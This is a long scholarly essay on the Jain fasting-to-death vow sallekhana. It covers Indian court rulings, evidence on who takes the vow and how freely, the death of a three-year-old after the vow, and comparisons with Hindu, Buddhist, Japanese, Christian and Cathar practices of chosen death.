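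A dying Jain now has a much stronger legal basis for refusing a ventilator, further drugs or a hospital bed, and needs no religious reason to do so. For someone like the solicitor's mother, this may be much of what she wanted. The High Court's statement that even extraordinary circumstances make no difference is also harder to defend than it was in 2015, at least for people close to death.

But *Common Cause* was about medical treatment. Most people who take the sallekhana vow give up ordinary food, which they could still eat without a doctor's help. The decision also does little to help someone who is old and frail but not terminally ill.

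In March 2026, the Supreme Court applied these principles for the first time to allow the withdrawal of life support, according to *After Harish Rana's 'right to die', SC now hears a case* (Mohanty, 2026). The patient, Harish Rana, was 32 and had been in a coma for more than twelve years. He could breathe without a machine but depended on a feeding tube, so his life support was food and water.

Rana's case is more relevant to sallekhana than one about a ventilator would be, because it shows that Indian law allows people, in some circumstances, to stop feeding a patient who will die as a result. But tube feeding is a medical procedure, and doctors had to assess whether it still benefited Rana, who could not decide for himself. A Jain who takes the vow decides for herself and asks a religious teacher to approve it. One could argue that a conscious adult should have at least as much say over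 her own food as a family has over an unconscious man's feeding tube, but the Court would still have to decide whether to extend the principle to ordinary eating.

### The Sabarimala reference

The essential practice test may change soon because of a dispute over Sabarimala, a Hindu temple in Kerala that by custom did not admit women between the ages of 10 and 50. The Supreme Court struck down the custom in 2018 by four votes to one. When asked to reconsider, the judges referred seven broader questions about religious freedom to a larger bench.

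Nine judges heard arguments for 16 days in April and May 2026. On the first day, the central government's lawyer urged them to move away from the essential practice test, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Sabarimala Reference*. On the fifth day, lawyers who wanted the 2018 decision reviewed called the test "unstable" and "unworkable", the Supreme Court Observer reported. After the hearings, the judges reserved their decision. On 25 November, Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December* reported that the decision would probably come by 18 December 2026.

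Other cases are already on hold for the Sabarimala verdict. Hindustan Times' *Muslim inheritance challenge may hinge on Sabarimala verdict* (2026) reported that in September the Supreme Court suggested postponing a challenge to Muslim inheritance rules until after that decision. The sallekhana appeal depends on some of the same articles of the Constitution.

If the nine judges abandon the test, the High Court's first ground will fail. Jains would no longer need to prove that the fast is essential, let alone the only way to moksha. Their opponents could still use the second ground to argue that a ban protects health or morality. That debate would be more useful than the one in 2015 because it would be about whether the fast harms people and what safeguards might prevent the harm.

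If the judges keep the test, much will depend on how strictly they define it. They could reject the requirement that a practice be the only way to salvation and still hold that optional practices are not protected.

Another of the seven questions is whether someone outside a religious group may challenge its practices through public interest litigation, according to LiveLaw's *Sabarimala Reference* (2026). In one of the Jain appeals, the appellants object that Soni is not a Jain and does not understand the vow. If the judges decide that outsiders may not bring such cases, petitions like his could fail before the court considers moksha. But a Jain could still bring one, and the police could still charge a teacher or relative with abetment.

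## Who takes the vow, and how freely do they choose it?

Most estimates of how many Jains fast to death each year fall between 200 and 550. Most of them are old, many are seriously ill, and in Indian cities today most seem to be lay women. How freely they choose is harder to find out, because by the time a researcher hears of a fast, the person fasting is often too weak to talk or no longer wants to. Most of the evidence therefore comes from relatives and teachers.

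### How many people take the vow?

The most quoted figure, about 240 deaths by sallekhana a year, comes from the writer D. S. Baya, who called it conservative. The anthropologist Miki Chase explains in *Research on Santhara Amid Legal Disputation* (2021) that Baya extrapolated it from media reports of deaths between 1994 and 2003. His sample contained 350 deaths, according to Knowt's *Ritual Death in a Secular State*, a set of study notes on a 2019 paper by the scholar Sethi. That is 35 deaths a year, about a seventh of his estimate, so the estimate depends heavily on how he extrapolated.

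Babulal Jain Ujjwal, who also compiled cases, gave figures of 465 cases for 2008 and 550 for 2009. The scholar Billimoria estimated in 1992 that there were only five to ten a year, but acknowledged that many might go unreported. Chase's fieldwork suggested a number closer to Ujjwal's than to Baya's. She also thinks more lay people have taken the vow since the Rajasthan case began in 2006, because press coverage and social media have made the practice better known and more admired.

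The count also depends on which fasts become public and which qualify as sallekhana. Baya relied on public mentions, so he would have missed a fast that a family kept to itself. Chase found that Jains sometimes quietly doubt whether a fast that a family has announced counts as sallekhana. Some hold that no lay person's fast counts.

If India's roughly 4.5 million Jains die at about the national rate of six or seven per thousand each year, then about 27,000 to 32,000 Jains die annually. Baya's count of 240 fasts would be just under 1% of those deaths, and Ujjwal's 550 about 2%. These percentages are rough, because the census probably misses some Jains, and their death rate may differ from the national one, since they are richer than most Indians but probably older on average. The counts of fasts are even less certain. Still, it seems safe to say that at least nineteen in twenty Jains die in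 some other way.

### Age, illness and religious status

Nearly all the people in news reports are over sixty. Vimla Devi, whose death became part of the Rajasthan case, was 60. Amar Chand, who died in Ajmer a few days after her, was 76 and had been ill for some time, according to a BBC report quoted by The Pluralism Project (2006). Badni Devi, the subject of The Quint's *82-Year-Old Woman Undertakes Santhara to Renounce Her Life*, was fasting when the Supreme Court suspended the ban.

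Accounts of the vow often mention cancer. *Di religious devotees wey dey choose death by fasting*, Natarajan's BBC World Service report in Pidgin, describes Sayar Devi Modi, who was 88 when a biopsy in June 2024 showed that her cervical cancer was spreading. About three weeks later, she told her family that she would refuse treatment and take the vow.

Chase has also studied women who expected their minds to fail, according to *Unmaking the Medicalized Body* (2025), a UC Davis announcement of one of her talks. A woman who waits until death is near may no longer be able to consent, but taking the vow while her mind is clear may mean giving up several years of life.

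In Baya's sample, the two branches of Jainism differed sharply in who took the vow. Of the Digambaras who took it, 46% were monks, 39% were nuns, and less than 2% were lay men and women. (The study notes do not account for the rest.) Most of the Svetambaras who took it were lay followers.

This difference partly reflects how people are classified. Chase reports that a Digambara householder has to take monastic initiation and leave home to fast, whereas a Svetambara can fast at home as a layperson. Two grandmothers with the same illness and equally ordinary lives might therefore be counted differently, one as a nun and the other as a laywoman.

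### Thirty families in Mumbai

Chase did 15 months of doctoral fieldwork in India in 2019 and 2020, among Jains in Jaipur, Haryana and Mumbai. She meant her research partly as an answer to a complaint in the transcripts of the Rajasthan case that nobody had done a modern field study of the fast.

Between January and March 2020, Miki Chase spoke with 30 families in Mumbai in which someone was fasting under the vow or had died that way within the past year or so. Of those who took the vow, 23 were women and seven were men. Her later project description, on Harvard Divinity School's *Miki Chase* page, states that laywomen are most of those who take the vow in urban India.

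When Chase asked why more women than men take the vow, many people told her that women spend more time at home and are more devout. Some said with pride that women are fighters who are used to sacrifice. Others said that women kill more small creatures when they clean the house and so have more to atone for. Women also tend to outlive their husbands, so there are more very old women than very old men. That probably explains some of the difference, but hardly a ratio of three to one.

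Chase hoped to speak with people who were fasting, but she seldom could. Even when she learned of a fast days or weeks before the death, the person had vowed to withdraw from the world and was unwilling or unable to speak. Sometimes she arrived only for the funeral procession. Her research is therefore much better evidence of how families understand these deaths than of what the people who died were thinking.

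Her sample may also lean towards happier cases, because a family that is proud of a mother's fast has more reason to talk to a visiting anthropologist than a family that bullied her into it.

### Nirmala Shah

Chase gives the fullest account of Nirmala Shah, whose story her son Sanjay told. Doctors in Mumbai treated her for cancer in about 2016, and she seemed to recover. When it came back in 2019, she wanted no more conventional treatment, but her children persuaded her to have chemotherapy. It had severe side effects, and the cancer returned soon after the treatment ended. She then begged them "with folded hands" to stop. Her doctors had nothing else to offer and thought she had a year at most, so the family took her home.

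There she refused more and more of what they gave her. At first they thought she could not swallow, but they later concluded that she had already begun the fast in her own mind. They went to their religious teacher, who came to the flat and asked why she was refusing everything. She replied that she would have it all with Simandhar Swami, a tirthankara whom Jains believe to be alive and teaching in another land. The teacher offered her a form of the vow that let her keep some comforts. She accepted the vow but turned down the comforts, and everyone in the family gave permission.

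Her composure astonished Sanjay. His mother had never managed even a one-day fast before, because fasting made her sick, and she had always felt guilty about it. He insisted she must have been in pain and could not explain why she never showed it. On the last morning, though, the family saw her grimace, and tears came from her eyes as she died.

If Sanjay's account is accurate, nobody pressured his mother to take the vow. Her children had pushed her to have more treatment, and she knew her prognosis.

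But the case also departs from the rules. The teacher should consent before the fast begins, but here he consented after she had largely stopped eating, so he could hardly screen her. On his visits he would ask whether she felt drawn to the vow, which is close to suggesting it. Her hope of enjoying everything in Simandhar Swami's land also sounds rather like the longing for the next world that a Svetambara list counts as a fault. These departures suggest that the safeguards are looser in a real household than they look in a manual, but not that she was forced.

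### Honour for the family

Critics say some families push old relatives into the vow for honour, or to be rid of them. According to Knowt, there is gossip that the fast is a way to dispose of women who are no longer useful, or to deprive them of property.

Plenty of evidence shows that the fast brings honour. The Pluralism Project's *Jain Nun Fasts to her Death in Ganj Basoda* (2005) quotes an Associated Press report that thousands of people came to the cremation of Ratan Bai, aged 75. Religion News Service's *Aid to dying* (2016) mentions newspaper announcements praising the monks, nuns and lay people who had taken the vow. Strangers came to Sayar Devi's house for her blessing, and her grandson said it did not feel like a place of death.

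In *Surviving Images*, Chase describes how families photograph and film the fast, share daily updates by phone, and sometimes treat the pictures as signs of piety or prestige. A typical picture shows the person in white with folded hands, the gesture that marks consent. It does not show how the family reached the decision or how much the person suffered. Chase thinks such pictures help families settle doubts about whether the person chose freely or relatives arranged the vow.

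A family that gains honour from a member's vow has a motive to pressure them, but this does not mean that it applies pressure. Parents also gain honour when a daughter becomes a surgeon, whether they bullied her into it or would have preferred her to take over the family shop.

Several relatives in these accounts were reluctant. Badni Devi's son told The Quint that the family had been relieved when the High Court banned the fast, and that they were learning to accept her decision. Bajzelj and Dhanani (2025), announcing a lecture by Chase, mention a woman called Jethiben who spent years moving towards renunciation in small steps and finally left home against her family's wishes.

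The same announcement describes a very different case, in which a woman called Manishaben was declining in health and her children, in desperation, acted as her proxies and "gave" her the vow. They may well have done this out of love, and she may have wanted it. But they made the decision, and most defences of sallekhana assume that the person who fasts makes it.

### Wanting not to be a burden

Pressure to take the vow can come from social expectations rather than from a specific person. Chase argues that the vow, as elderly laywomen practise it, shifts the burdens of ageing and death within the household, and that it fits the existing expectation that mothers and old women put themselves last. In *Rethinking Theorization(s) of Jain Ritual from the Domestic Dying Space* (2024), she treats the fast as continuous with the many small acts of giving up food in a Jain woman's life at home.

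A widow who has eaten after everyone else for sixty years, and who hates the thought of her daughter-in-law having to wash her, might take the vow gladly, without anyone suggesting it. She would be offended if someone said she was not free, but she might have waited if her family could afford a nurse.

A woman's vow can be a free choice based on her own values and still have been shaped from the start by an unfair division of work. That unfairness is a good reason to make sure she has care and pain relief before anyone accepts her vow, but a weak reason to overrule her, because nearly everybody's deepest values come from how they grew up. Competent adults in several countries also choose to stop eating and drinking near the end of life without any religious vow, so the decision alone doesn't show that someone was pressured.

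We usually cannot find out what someone who takes the vow would have done in other circumstances. In a 2020 essay, Chase discusses a woman in Indore who left hospital after treatment for Covid-19, took the vow and died on her 64th birthday. According to a headline, she had recovered, but a doctor at the hospital said her lungs were badly damaged. Chase says we cannot know whether she would have made the same decision after, say, another heart operation in an ordinary year.

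### Can a person stop?

A more serious charge is that people who want to give up the fast may not be able to. WNYC's *Fasting To The Death* reports that a person can end the fast at any point, although the religious rules allow this only before the lifelong vow. According to critics whose views the BBC reported in 2014, pressure and the fear of shame make it impossible to turn back once a family has announced a fast.

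The most worrying evidence comes from Steven Vose, an expert on Jainism at the University of Colorado Denver who is not campaigning against the practice. He told Natarajan that the person may ask for food or water as the body fights to save itself, that the people around them may not provide it, and that Jains recognise this as part of the end. He was speaking generally, not about a particular death. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

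If a person who is fasting asks for food, the people at the bedside could defend refusing it by saying that they are keeping a promise. A man trying to give up smoking may ask his wife to hide his cigarettes and ignore his pleading, and if she does, she is respecting what he really wants. Similarly, a person who took the vow with a clear mind may have expected to feel hungry and wanted help resisting it, so hunger alone doesn't mean that they have changed their mind.

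But the smoker can tell his wife next week that he has changed his mind and wants to smoke. The person fasting may die before then, and a relative cannot tell whether a request for water comes from the body's drive to live or from a new decision. Offering food and water whenever the person asks would be safer. Someone who still wants to fast can refuse again, and someone who has changed their mind will live longer. A devout Jain might object that a confused person could then break the vow they cared about most. That would be a real loss to them, but it seems a smaller wrong than withholding water from someone who has decided to live.

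Even families who fully support the vow can find it hard to watch. Chase, who has witnessed dozens of final fasts, told Natarajan about a man with terminal cancer who was in great pain. His relatives were proud of him but struggled to see him suffer. In another family, a daughter-in-law said it was their duty to encourage the dying woman in her resolve, so they sang devotional songs to her. This was probably a comfort if she still wanted to continue, but if she had begun to have doubts, it would have been hard to say so.

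### Does publicity protect old people?

Jains often answer the charge that people are pressured into the vow by pointing to how public it is. *Santhara in Late Life*, a study that draws on interviews with preachers and with relatives of people who took the vow, finds that the methodical ritual and the community's approval make it harder to abuse old people. The argument has some merit, since a son who wanted to neglect his mother would find it harder to hide with a monk and neighbours at her bedside.

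Visitors are a good protection against secret neglect, but they can make it harder to withdraw from the fast. A woman who privately tells her daughter that she would like some soup risks very little. If five hundred people have already touched her feet and her photograph is in the newspaper, she might feel that eating would let everyone down.

The study relies on interviews with the people whose conduct is in question. Relatives who had forced someone to fast would be unlikely to admit it, and preachers have a religious stake in the answer. The critics have produced very little evidence. The lack of complaints to the police in the Rajasthan case is weak evidence in the Jains' favour, because the person best placed to complain would be dying and surrounded by relatives.

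Published accounts suggest that at least some people choose the vow themselves, against their family's wishes, while others have it chosen for them. The accounts don't show how common either case is. Someone from outside the family would have a much better chance of finding out by speaking to each person alone, before the vow and again during the fast.

### Viyana Jain

The teacher's judgement is the main safeguard in the Jain system, and a recent death in Indore showed how it can fail. Viyana Jain was the only child of Piyush and Varsha Jain, both IT professionals. Doctors diagnosed her with a brain tumour in December 2024. She had surgery in Mumbai, but her condition worsened. On 21 March 2025, when she was three, her parents took her to see a monk, Rajesh Muni Maharaj.

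NDTV's *Terminally Ill 3-Year-Old 'Fasts To Death' In Jain Ritual, Experts Raise Concerns* (2025) reports on the death of three-year-old Viyana. Her father said the family had not gone to the monk for the vow, but the monk told them her condition was serious and suggested it, and everyone in the family agreed. Her mother said Viyana died ten minutes after the ceremony. The monk, who has reportedly guided more than a hundred people through the vow, claimed she had the religious understanding of a 50-year-old.

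The parents later obtained a certificate from an organisation called the Golden Book of World Records, which named Viyana as the youngest person to take the vow. The certificate made the death widely known in early May. The police in Indore said nobody had told them about the death.

On 9 May, Pranshu Jain, a 23-year-old social worker in the city, petitioned the Madhya Pradesh High Court to ban the vow for anyone under 18 and for people of unsound mind, and to order action against those who administer it to them. In June the judges told him to add the parents to the case, partly so that the court could confirm the certificate, his lawyer said in The Week's *Impose ban on 'Santhara' vow for minors 'persons of unsound mind'* (2025).

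On 8 July 2025, Justices Vivek Rusia and Binod Kumar Dwivedi issued notices asking the parents, the central and state governments, the police and the National Human Rights Commission to respond. Malpani (2025), in *M.P. High Court issues notice over minor's death linked to Jain ritual*, reported that the petitioner had also requested an interim ban, which the judges would consider after the replies. The next hearing, according to Malpani, was tentatively set for 25 August. No ruling appears to have followed.

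Live Law's *MP High Court Issues Notice On PIL Over Minor's Death* (2025) reports that the petition alleges the family left Viyana in a room to starve. Her parents say that she was already having difficulty eating and drinking, and died within minutes of the ceremony. If they are right, the tumour killed her and the vow did not hasten her death, so it would be hard to convict anyone of causing it. Abetment of suicide would be an odd charge in any case, since a three-year-old can hardly intend to end her life.

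### Why consent cannot defend a child's vow

Even if the parents' account is accurate, the arguments Jains usually make for sallekhana do not apply to Viyana's vow. A three-year-old cannot ask for the vow, understand that it leads to death or give up the passions. The monk conceded this when he remarked on her religious understanding, because he evidently felt that she needed an adult's understanding for the vow to be valid.

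Her parents' agreement does not substitute for her own consent. Roy, an Indian law student, argues in the article *Holy Harm* that a child's consent to death is void in Indian law and that parents cannot supply it on religious grounds. She compares the case to those in which courts have allowed blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses against the parents' wishes. The comparison is imperfect because a transfusion can save a child, whereas Viyana may have been beyond saving. Parents and doctors sometimes have to stop treating a dying child, but they should base that decision on what would spare the child suffering, which does not require her to take a vow.

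Pahwa (2026) reports in *Adult Woman Free To Become Jain Saadhvi Despite Parents' Objection* that the same High Court recently granted relief to a 20-year-old woman who wanted to become a Jain nun and sought protection from her parents' alleged coercion. Unlike her, Viyana had made no decision of her own for a court to protect, so a ban on giving the vow to small children would not override any choice of theirs.

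Jains can reasonably reply that what Viyana received was not sallekhana, because the person must understand and consent, a Jain rule that the petition also relies on. On that view, an adult's vow remains as defensible as before. But the case still weakens the claim that teachers can be trusted to enforce the rules, because an experienced monk suggested the vow to the parents of a toddler and they accepted.

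The same argument applies to adults who can no longer decide for themselves. If a child's parents cannot take the vow for her, it is hard to see why Manishaben's children could take it for their mother, unless she had clearly asked them to while she was still able.

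## Which other religions have honoured a chosen death, and how do the practices differ?

Hindus, Buddhists and Christians have all condemned suicide in general while honouring certain people who chose to die. The practices seem similar but differ in the part death plays. A person may want death itself, die to achieve something else, accept death rather than break a rule, or only threaten to die. The practices also differ in what people expect to happen to them after death, who may choose to die and when, and how much historians can find out about them.

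### Hindu fasting to death

Prayopavesa, the Hindu practice of resolving to die by fasting, most closely resembles sallekhana. Caillat thinks that in classical India both Hindus and Buddhists normally recommended or tolerated death by fasting, at least for someone who knew the end was near. Unlike the Jains, they never settled on one clear answer about when suicide is allowed.

Hindu lawgivers at first forbade people to kill themselves. According to "Vānaprastha", a chapter in the legal historian P. V. Kane's *History of Dharmaśāstra*, Parasara warned that those who did so out of extreme pride, rage, distress or fear would spend sixty thousand years in hell. Yama prescribed a fine of two hundred coins for anyone who survived an attempt, and one coin for each of his friends and sons. Parasara's list of motives resembles the Jain list of passions, and it doesn't cover people who choose death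 calmly.

Other rules made exceptions, including one by Manu, the legendary author of the best-known law book, for forest hermits, men who had left their households in old age. A hermit could set out on a final walk called the Great Journey if he felt that death was near, or if he had an incurable disease and could no longer perform his duties. Atri made exceptions for people over seventy, people too weak to keep themselves ritually clean, and people whom doctors could no longer help. Their relatives could mourn them and perform the rites denied to suicides. Other authorities gave similar permission to a householder who was gravely ill or very old, no longer desired pleasure and had finished his tasks.

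Most of these conditions resemble the Jain ones, since Samantabhadra's four situations also involve people who may soon be unable to carry out their religious duties. But Hindu lawgivers went further than the Jains by letting people end their lives at certain holy places in the hope of escaping rebirth, apparently whether or not they were ill, and by prescribing death as a penance for some grave sins. One lawgiver, Harita, objected to these penances because he thought that anyone who takes a life, including his own, becomes an outcast.

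The Jain rule against wanting either life or death has an almost exact Hindu counterpart. In Ethics of Suicide's *Dharmashastra*, a translated selection from the Hindu law books, Manu writes of the ascetic, "Let him not desire to die, let him not desire to live", and says he should wait for his time as a servant waits for his wages. Manu also allows the final walk to death, so Hindus face the same puzzle as Jains about how someone can choose to die without wanting to.

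According to a verse of the Hindu *Garuda Purana* that Caillat quotes, someone who correctly takes the vow of fasting as death approaches will never be reborn, but a Jain who takes the vow of sallekhana today expects at least one more life.

According to Hinduism Today (2023), prayopavesa among modern Hindus must be voluntary, publicly declared and unassisted, and the person must be calm and of sound mind. The ban on assistance is a large difference from sallekhana, in which a teacher gives permission and attendants stay until the end. The magazine's founder, Satguru Sivaya Subramuniyaswami, died by prayopavesa in 2001 when he had terminal cancer, so its account may be biased in favour of the practice.

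The same article gives King Parikshit, from the *Bhagavata Purana*, as an early example. He is an odd choice because a curse had already condemned him to die of a snakebite within days. He gave up food and listened to a sage until the snake killed him. If his death counts as prayopavesa, the fast does not have to cause the death.

The law books show what lawyers allowed, but not how often people chose such a death. Inscriptions give better evidence for a few kings. History of Dharmaśāstra mentions Dhanga, a Chandella king who is supposed to have lived for over a hundred years and then given up his body at the holy city of Prayaga while contemplating the god Rudra. The inscription may exaggerate his age to flatter him, but it shows that a royal family wanted to publicize this kind of death.

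*Traverses on Less Trodden Path of Indian Philosophy and Religion* argues that fasting to death must have been common in the Middle Ages, because a chronicle of Kashmir mentions royal officers who supervised such fasts. These officers are weak evidence, because many people who fasted in medieval Kashmir did not intend to die. The book also reports that normally only accomplished ascetics had permission to end their lives, and that some Hindu texts forbid the practice in the present age.

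### Fasting to get something

Prayopavesa is also the name of an old way of collecting debts. In *Dying to redress the grievance of another*, Nemec explains that a creditor would sit at the debtor's door and refuse to eat until he was paid. The debtor was supposed to fast too. In the epics, only Brahmins could use this method, and a person who drove a petitioner to kill himself would go to hell. The creditor expected the debtor to pay before anyone died.

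Nemec shows that Brahmins in the *Rajatarangini*, the poet Kalhana's twelfth-century chronicle of Kashmir, often fasted on behalf of other people to make a king govern better. Kalhana also knew how easily people could misuse the practice. When King Harsha besieged a fortress in a neighbouring kingdom, its ruler bribed one of Harsha's officers, who persuaded the soldiers to fast to demand extra pay for serving abroad. Harsha's treasury was too far away for him to pay them, so his army abandoned the siege. The officers who supervised fasts in Kashmir may well have spent more time on people fasting to press demands than on ascetics fasting to death.

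A modern hunger striker uses the same threat. The Indian activist Sonam Wangchuk fasted over leaked medical school entrance exams. Police took him to hospital by force (Bakshi, *Sonam Wangchuk Protest*, 2026), and in July 2026 he started eating again after negotiations with the government (South China Morning Post, *Indian activist Sonam Wangchuk ends fast, but ‘cockroach’ protests to continue*, 2026).

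Some hunger strikers die, as Potti Sriramulu did in 1952 while fasting for a separate state for Telugu speakers. The government announced the new state only after his death. He was willing to die for it, but he would have eaten if the announcement had come a week earlier. No such concession could end the fast of a person who has taken the lifelong vow of sallekhana, because nobody else can give that person what they want.

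### Vinoba Bhave

Vinoba Bhave fasted in both of these ways. He was a follower of Gandhi who walked all over India persuading landowners to give land to the poor. In April 1979 he fasted to demand a national ban on killing cows. According to Vishwanath Tandon's biography, *Acharya Vinoba Bhave*, he stopped when the prime minister, Morarji Desai, promised in Parliament to amend the Constitution. The government fell before it could keep the promise.

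In early November 1982, when he was 87, Bhave had a heart attack. He was recovering when he began to refuse food, water and medicine. Indira Gandhi, now prime minister, visited him but could not change his mind. She could have offered to help with the law for which he had fasted three years earlier, but *Acharya Vinoba Bhave* contains no sign that he asked her for anything. He died later that month, on the day Jains commemorate Mahavira's final release.

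*Epilogue*, his attendants' account, quotes a medical bulletin in which the doctors wrote that he had "every possibility of a full recovery" until he stopped taking food, medicine and water. On his last morning, a Frenchwoman from his ashram begged him to drink. He laughed, gestured for her to drink the water herself, and pointed to a board with the names of God on it.

Hindus usually count Vinoba Bhave's death as prayopavesa, but others consider it a Jain death. *Acharya Vinoba Bhave in 21st Century* states that he accepted santhara as Jains describe it, and The Quint also calls his death by a Jain name. He admired the Jains, and Jain scholars compiled an anthology of their scriptures at his suggestion. But he apparently made no vow to a Jain teacher, and a teacher who had read the medical bulletin might have refused him. His age was in his favour, as it was for Shantisagara, the monk who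 was losing his sight.

Bhave used to say that after seventy a person's passport was ready and only the visa was missing. He also said that he believed in giving up his body before it gave him up. The first remark suggests that he was waiting for death and the second that he meant to choose when it came, and both fit what he did. Few religious deaths are so well documented. There are doctors' bulletins and attendants' notes, and a prime minister visited him, but neither the biography nor the attendants report that he explained his refusal.

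### Early Buddhist monks

Buddhists do not believe in a permanent soul. They believe that craving causes rebirth, and that rebirth ends when craving does. In the early Buddhist stories about monks who ended their own lives, the main question is therefore whether the monk had any craving left.

The Pali scriptures of early Buddhism tell of three such monks, Vakkali, Godhika and Channa, all seriously ill. Godhika repeatedly reaches a temporary freedom of mind and loses it because of his illness. When he reaches it again, he ends his life before he can lose it. Mara, the tempter in Buddhist legend, searches everywhere for Godhika's consciousness to see where he will be reborn. The Buddha explains that Mara will not find it, because Godhika has uprooted craving.

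The monk Channa is in great pain. Another monk, Sariputta, begs him to live and offers to find him suitable food, medicine and a nurse, but Channa answers that he already has them. After Channa's death, the Buddha says that he would blame a monk who laid down one body and took up another, but that Channa has not done this.

Godhika's reasoning is close to the Jain concern with the last moments of life, since he wants to die while his mind is in a good state. But he expects that he will not be reborn, and that nothing of him will live on in another world the way a Jain soul does. For him death is at most a way to avoid slipping back. Later Buddhist commentators disliked the idea that an enlightened monk would kill himself, and preferred to think these monks became enlightened only as they were dying.

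These stories are legends, and Buddhists have treated them as rare exceptions. A Buddhist monk who kills a person, or leads someone to suicide by praising death, must leave the order for good. A Jain teacher who told a sick woman about the saints who had fasted to death would run a serious risk of expulsion under this rule.

Buddhaghosa, a commentator who worked in Sri Lanka in the fifth century AD, discussed when a monk may stop eating. Caillat quotes a modern paraphrase by N. Tatia. A monk may stop taking food and medicine if he has a long illness that he cannot survive even with good care, and the people looking after him are exhausted. He may also do so if his illness is acute, he is convinced he cannot survive, and his spiritual goal seems within reach. Even a healthy monk may stop eating if he finds that begging for food interferes with his meditation and he wants to do nothing but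 meditate.

The healthy monk wants to meditate, and the sick one is giving up a treatment that no longer works, so death is not the aim in any of these cases. Buddhaghosa considered it a minor fault if a monk who had medicine and people to nurse him stopped eating because he wanted to die.

His concern for the nurses has no equivalent in Samantabhadra's list. It is considerate, but it also makes other people's tiredness a reason for a sick man to die. A monk who worried about being a burden might easily overestimate how tired his nurses were.

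### Self-burning in China

Some Chinese Buddhists chose a far more violent death, and they did not have to be ill. In the *Lotus Sutra*, one of the most popular Buddhist scriptures in East Asia, a bodhisattva (someone on the way to becoming a Buddha for the sake of all beings) burns his own body as an offering to a Buddha. Some monks and nuns followed his example. The French historian Jacques Gernet, whose study Caillat cites, examined cases from the fifth to the tenth century.

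These Buddhists meant their deaths as offerings, so death was closer to being the purpose of the act than it is in sallekhana. They hoped to come nearer to becoming Buddhas, usually through further lives. Some also wanted to end a drought or gain protection for Buddhism. The fifth-century monk Huiyi announced his intention to the emperor, who tried to talk him out of it. According to his biographer, Huiyi asked the emperor to let twenty people become monks. The emperor agreed, but Huiyi still went ahead, whereas a hunger striker would have stopped once the request was granted.

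Other Buddhists objected, including the monk Yijing, who had studied in India in the seventh century. He argued that what was right for a bodhisattva in a scripture was wrong for a monk who had promised to keep the monastic rules. Most of what we know comes from biographies by admirers, which include miracles. Yijing's objection is useful evidence that the practice was real, because he is unlikely to have argued against something that nobody did.

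### The self-mummified monks of northern Japan

Between about the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, a few ascetics in northern Japan tried to leave behind bodies that would not decay. They are called sokushinbutsu, which means "Buddhas in their own bodies". Most were based around Mount Yudono, in what is now Yamagata prefecture. They prepared through years of harsh discipline. About twenty of the bodies survive, and several sit robed in temples where people still pray to them.

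Their model was Kukai, the ninth-century founder of the Shingon school of Buddhism. His followers believe that he never died and still sits in meditation on Mount Koya, waiting for the next Buddha to appear. An ascetic who succeeded in following him would also remain in his body, in deep meditation, and continue to help people who came to him.

On this belief, the ascetic neither sought nor expected death. His attitude to the body was almost the reverse of the Jain one. In Pujyapada's analogy, a merchant saves his goods and lets the storehouse, which represents the body, burn. The Japanese ascetic hoped to make his body last for ever.

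The bodies prove that these men existed, but not that the legends about them are true. When Japanese scientists examined some of the bodies in the twentieth century, they found that followers had treated at least one after death to preserve it. Nobody knows how many other ascetics tried, because followers did not enshrine bodies that decayed.

### Christian martyrs and Augustine

Early Christian martyrs died at other people's hands, and most of them could have avoided it. In about AD 112 Pliny, a Roman governor, wrote to the emperor Trajan that he released people who denied being Christians and made an offering to the gods, and executed those who kept saying they were Christians. Pliny had no sympathy for Christians, so his letter is good evidence that they had this choice. The Christian accounts are more detailed but less reliable, because their writers wanted to inspire other believers.

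A typical martyr accepted death as the consequence of refusing to sacrifice. She expected to go to heaven, but if the judge had sent her home instead, she would have lost nothing that mattered to her. She resembles the merchant while he still hopes to put out the fire.

A few Christians were more eager. Ignatius, the bishop of Antioch, was being taken to Rome for execution early in the second century when he wrote to the Christians there and asked them not to save him. Other Christians discouraged such eagerness. In an early account of the martyrdom of Polycarp, bishop of Smyrna, a man named Quintus gives himself up and persuades others to join him, but he loses his nerve when he sees the wild animals and makes the sacrifice the Romans demand. The writer concludes that Christians should not praise people who volunteer. For a similar reason, Jains have a teacher decide whether someone is ready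 for the vow.

Augustine, a bishop in North Africa, turned this caution into a general rule. He began *The City of God* after the Goths sacked Rome in 410. Some Christian women had killed themselves to escape rape, and pagans mocked those who had not. Augustine defended the survivors by arguing that chastity belongs to the mind, so a woman who has not consented has lost none of it and has no reason to punish herself. He also argued that the commandment against killing contains no exception for killing oneself.

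Augustine knew that the Church already honoured some women who had killed themselves, and suggested that God might have given them a special command. He explained Samson's death in the same way, but said that nobody else should assume they had received such a command.

The *Acaranga Sutra* seems to let a monk end his life if he is about to lose his chastity against his will. Augustine would have disagreed, because he believed that chastity could not be lost unwillingly.

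Augustine also considered people who want to die before they can sin. If that were a good reason, he argued, everyone should die straight after baptism, when all their sins have been forgiven and they have had no time to sin again. He thought this obviously absurd. Jains can answer that a long life gives them time to remove more karma. Augustine's argument works better against a religion in which one ceremony removes every sin.

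### The Cathar endura

The Cathars were Christians in southern France and northern Italy, mainly in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, whom the Catholic Church condemned as heretics. According to the usual account, they believed that an evil power had made the physical world, that human souls were heavenly spirits trapped in bodies, and that a rite called the consolamentum freed the soul to return to heaven. Afterwards the person had to live without sex, meat, eggs or cheese, and a serious lapse undid the rite.

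Few Cathars could stay as pure as the consolamentum required for long, so most believers waited until they were dying to receive it. Some then kept a fast, called the endura, so as not to lose it. They accepted death as the result of staying pure, not as the means of salvation, which makes the endura more like Pujyapada's defence of sallekhana than any of the other Christian or Buddhist practices. But Jains reach the vow through years of discipline, while an ordinary Cathar believer could receive the consolamentum after a lifetime of eating meat.

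The best-known case is that of a baby in the village of Arques in the early fourteenth century. Her mother, Sibille Peyre, told an inquisitor that a Cathar holy man had given the rite to the sick girl, who was less than a year old, and had forbidden Sibille to give her any more milk. After he and Sibille's husband went out, Sibille could not bear it and fed her. Her husband was furious because he believed the girl had been certain of heaven until then. The girl lived for about another year. Like Viyana Jain, she was too young to ask for the rite or understand it.

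Modern historians doubt that the endura was common, though older Catholic writers sometimes claimed that it killed more Cathars than the Inquisition did. Nearly all the good evidence comes from a late revival of Catharism led by Pierre Autier, a notary from the Pyrenees, just after 1300. By then the Inquisition had made holy men so scarce that a family could not count on finding one again if the sick person recovered and lapsed. In earlier records, people who got better usually went back to eating.

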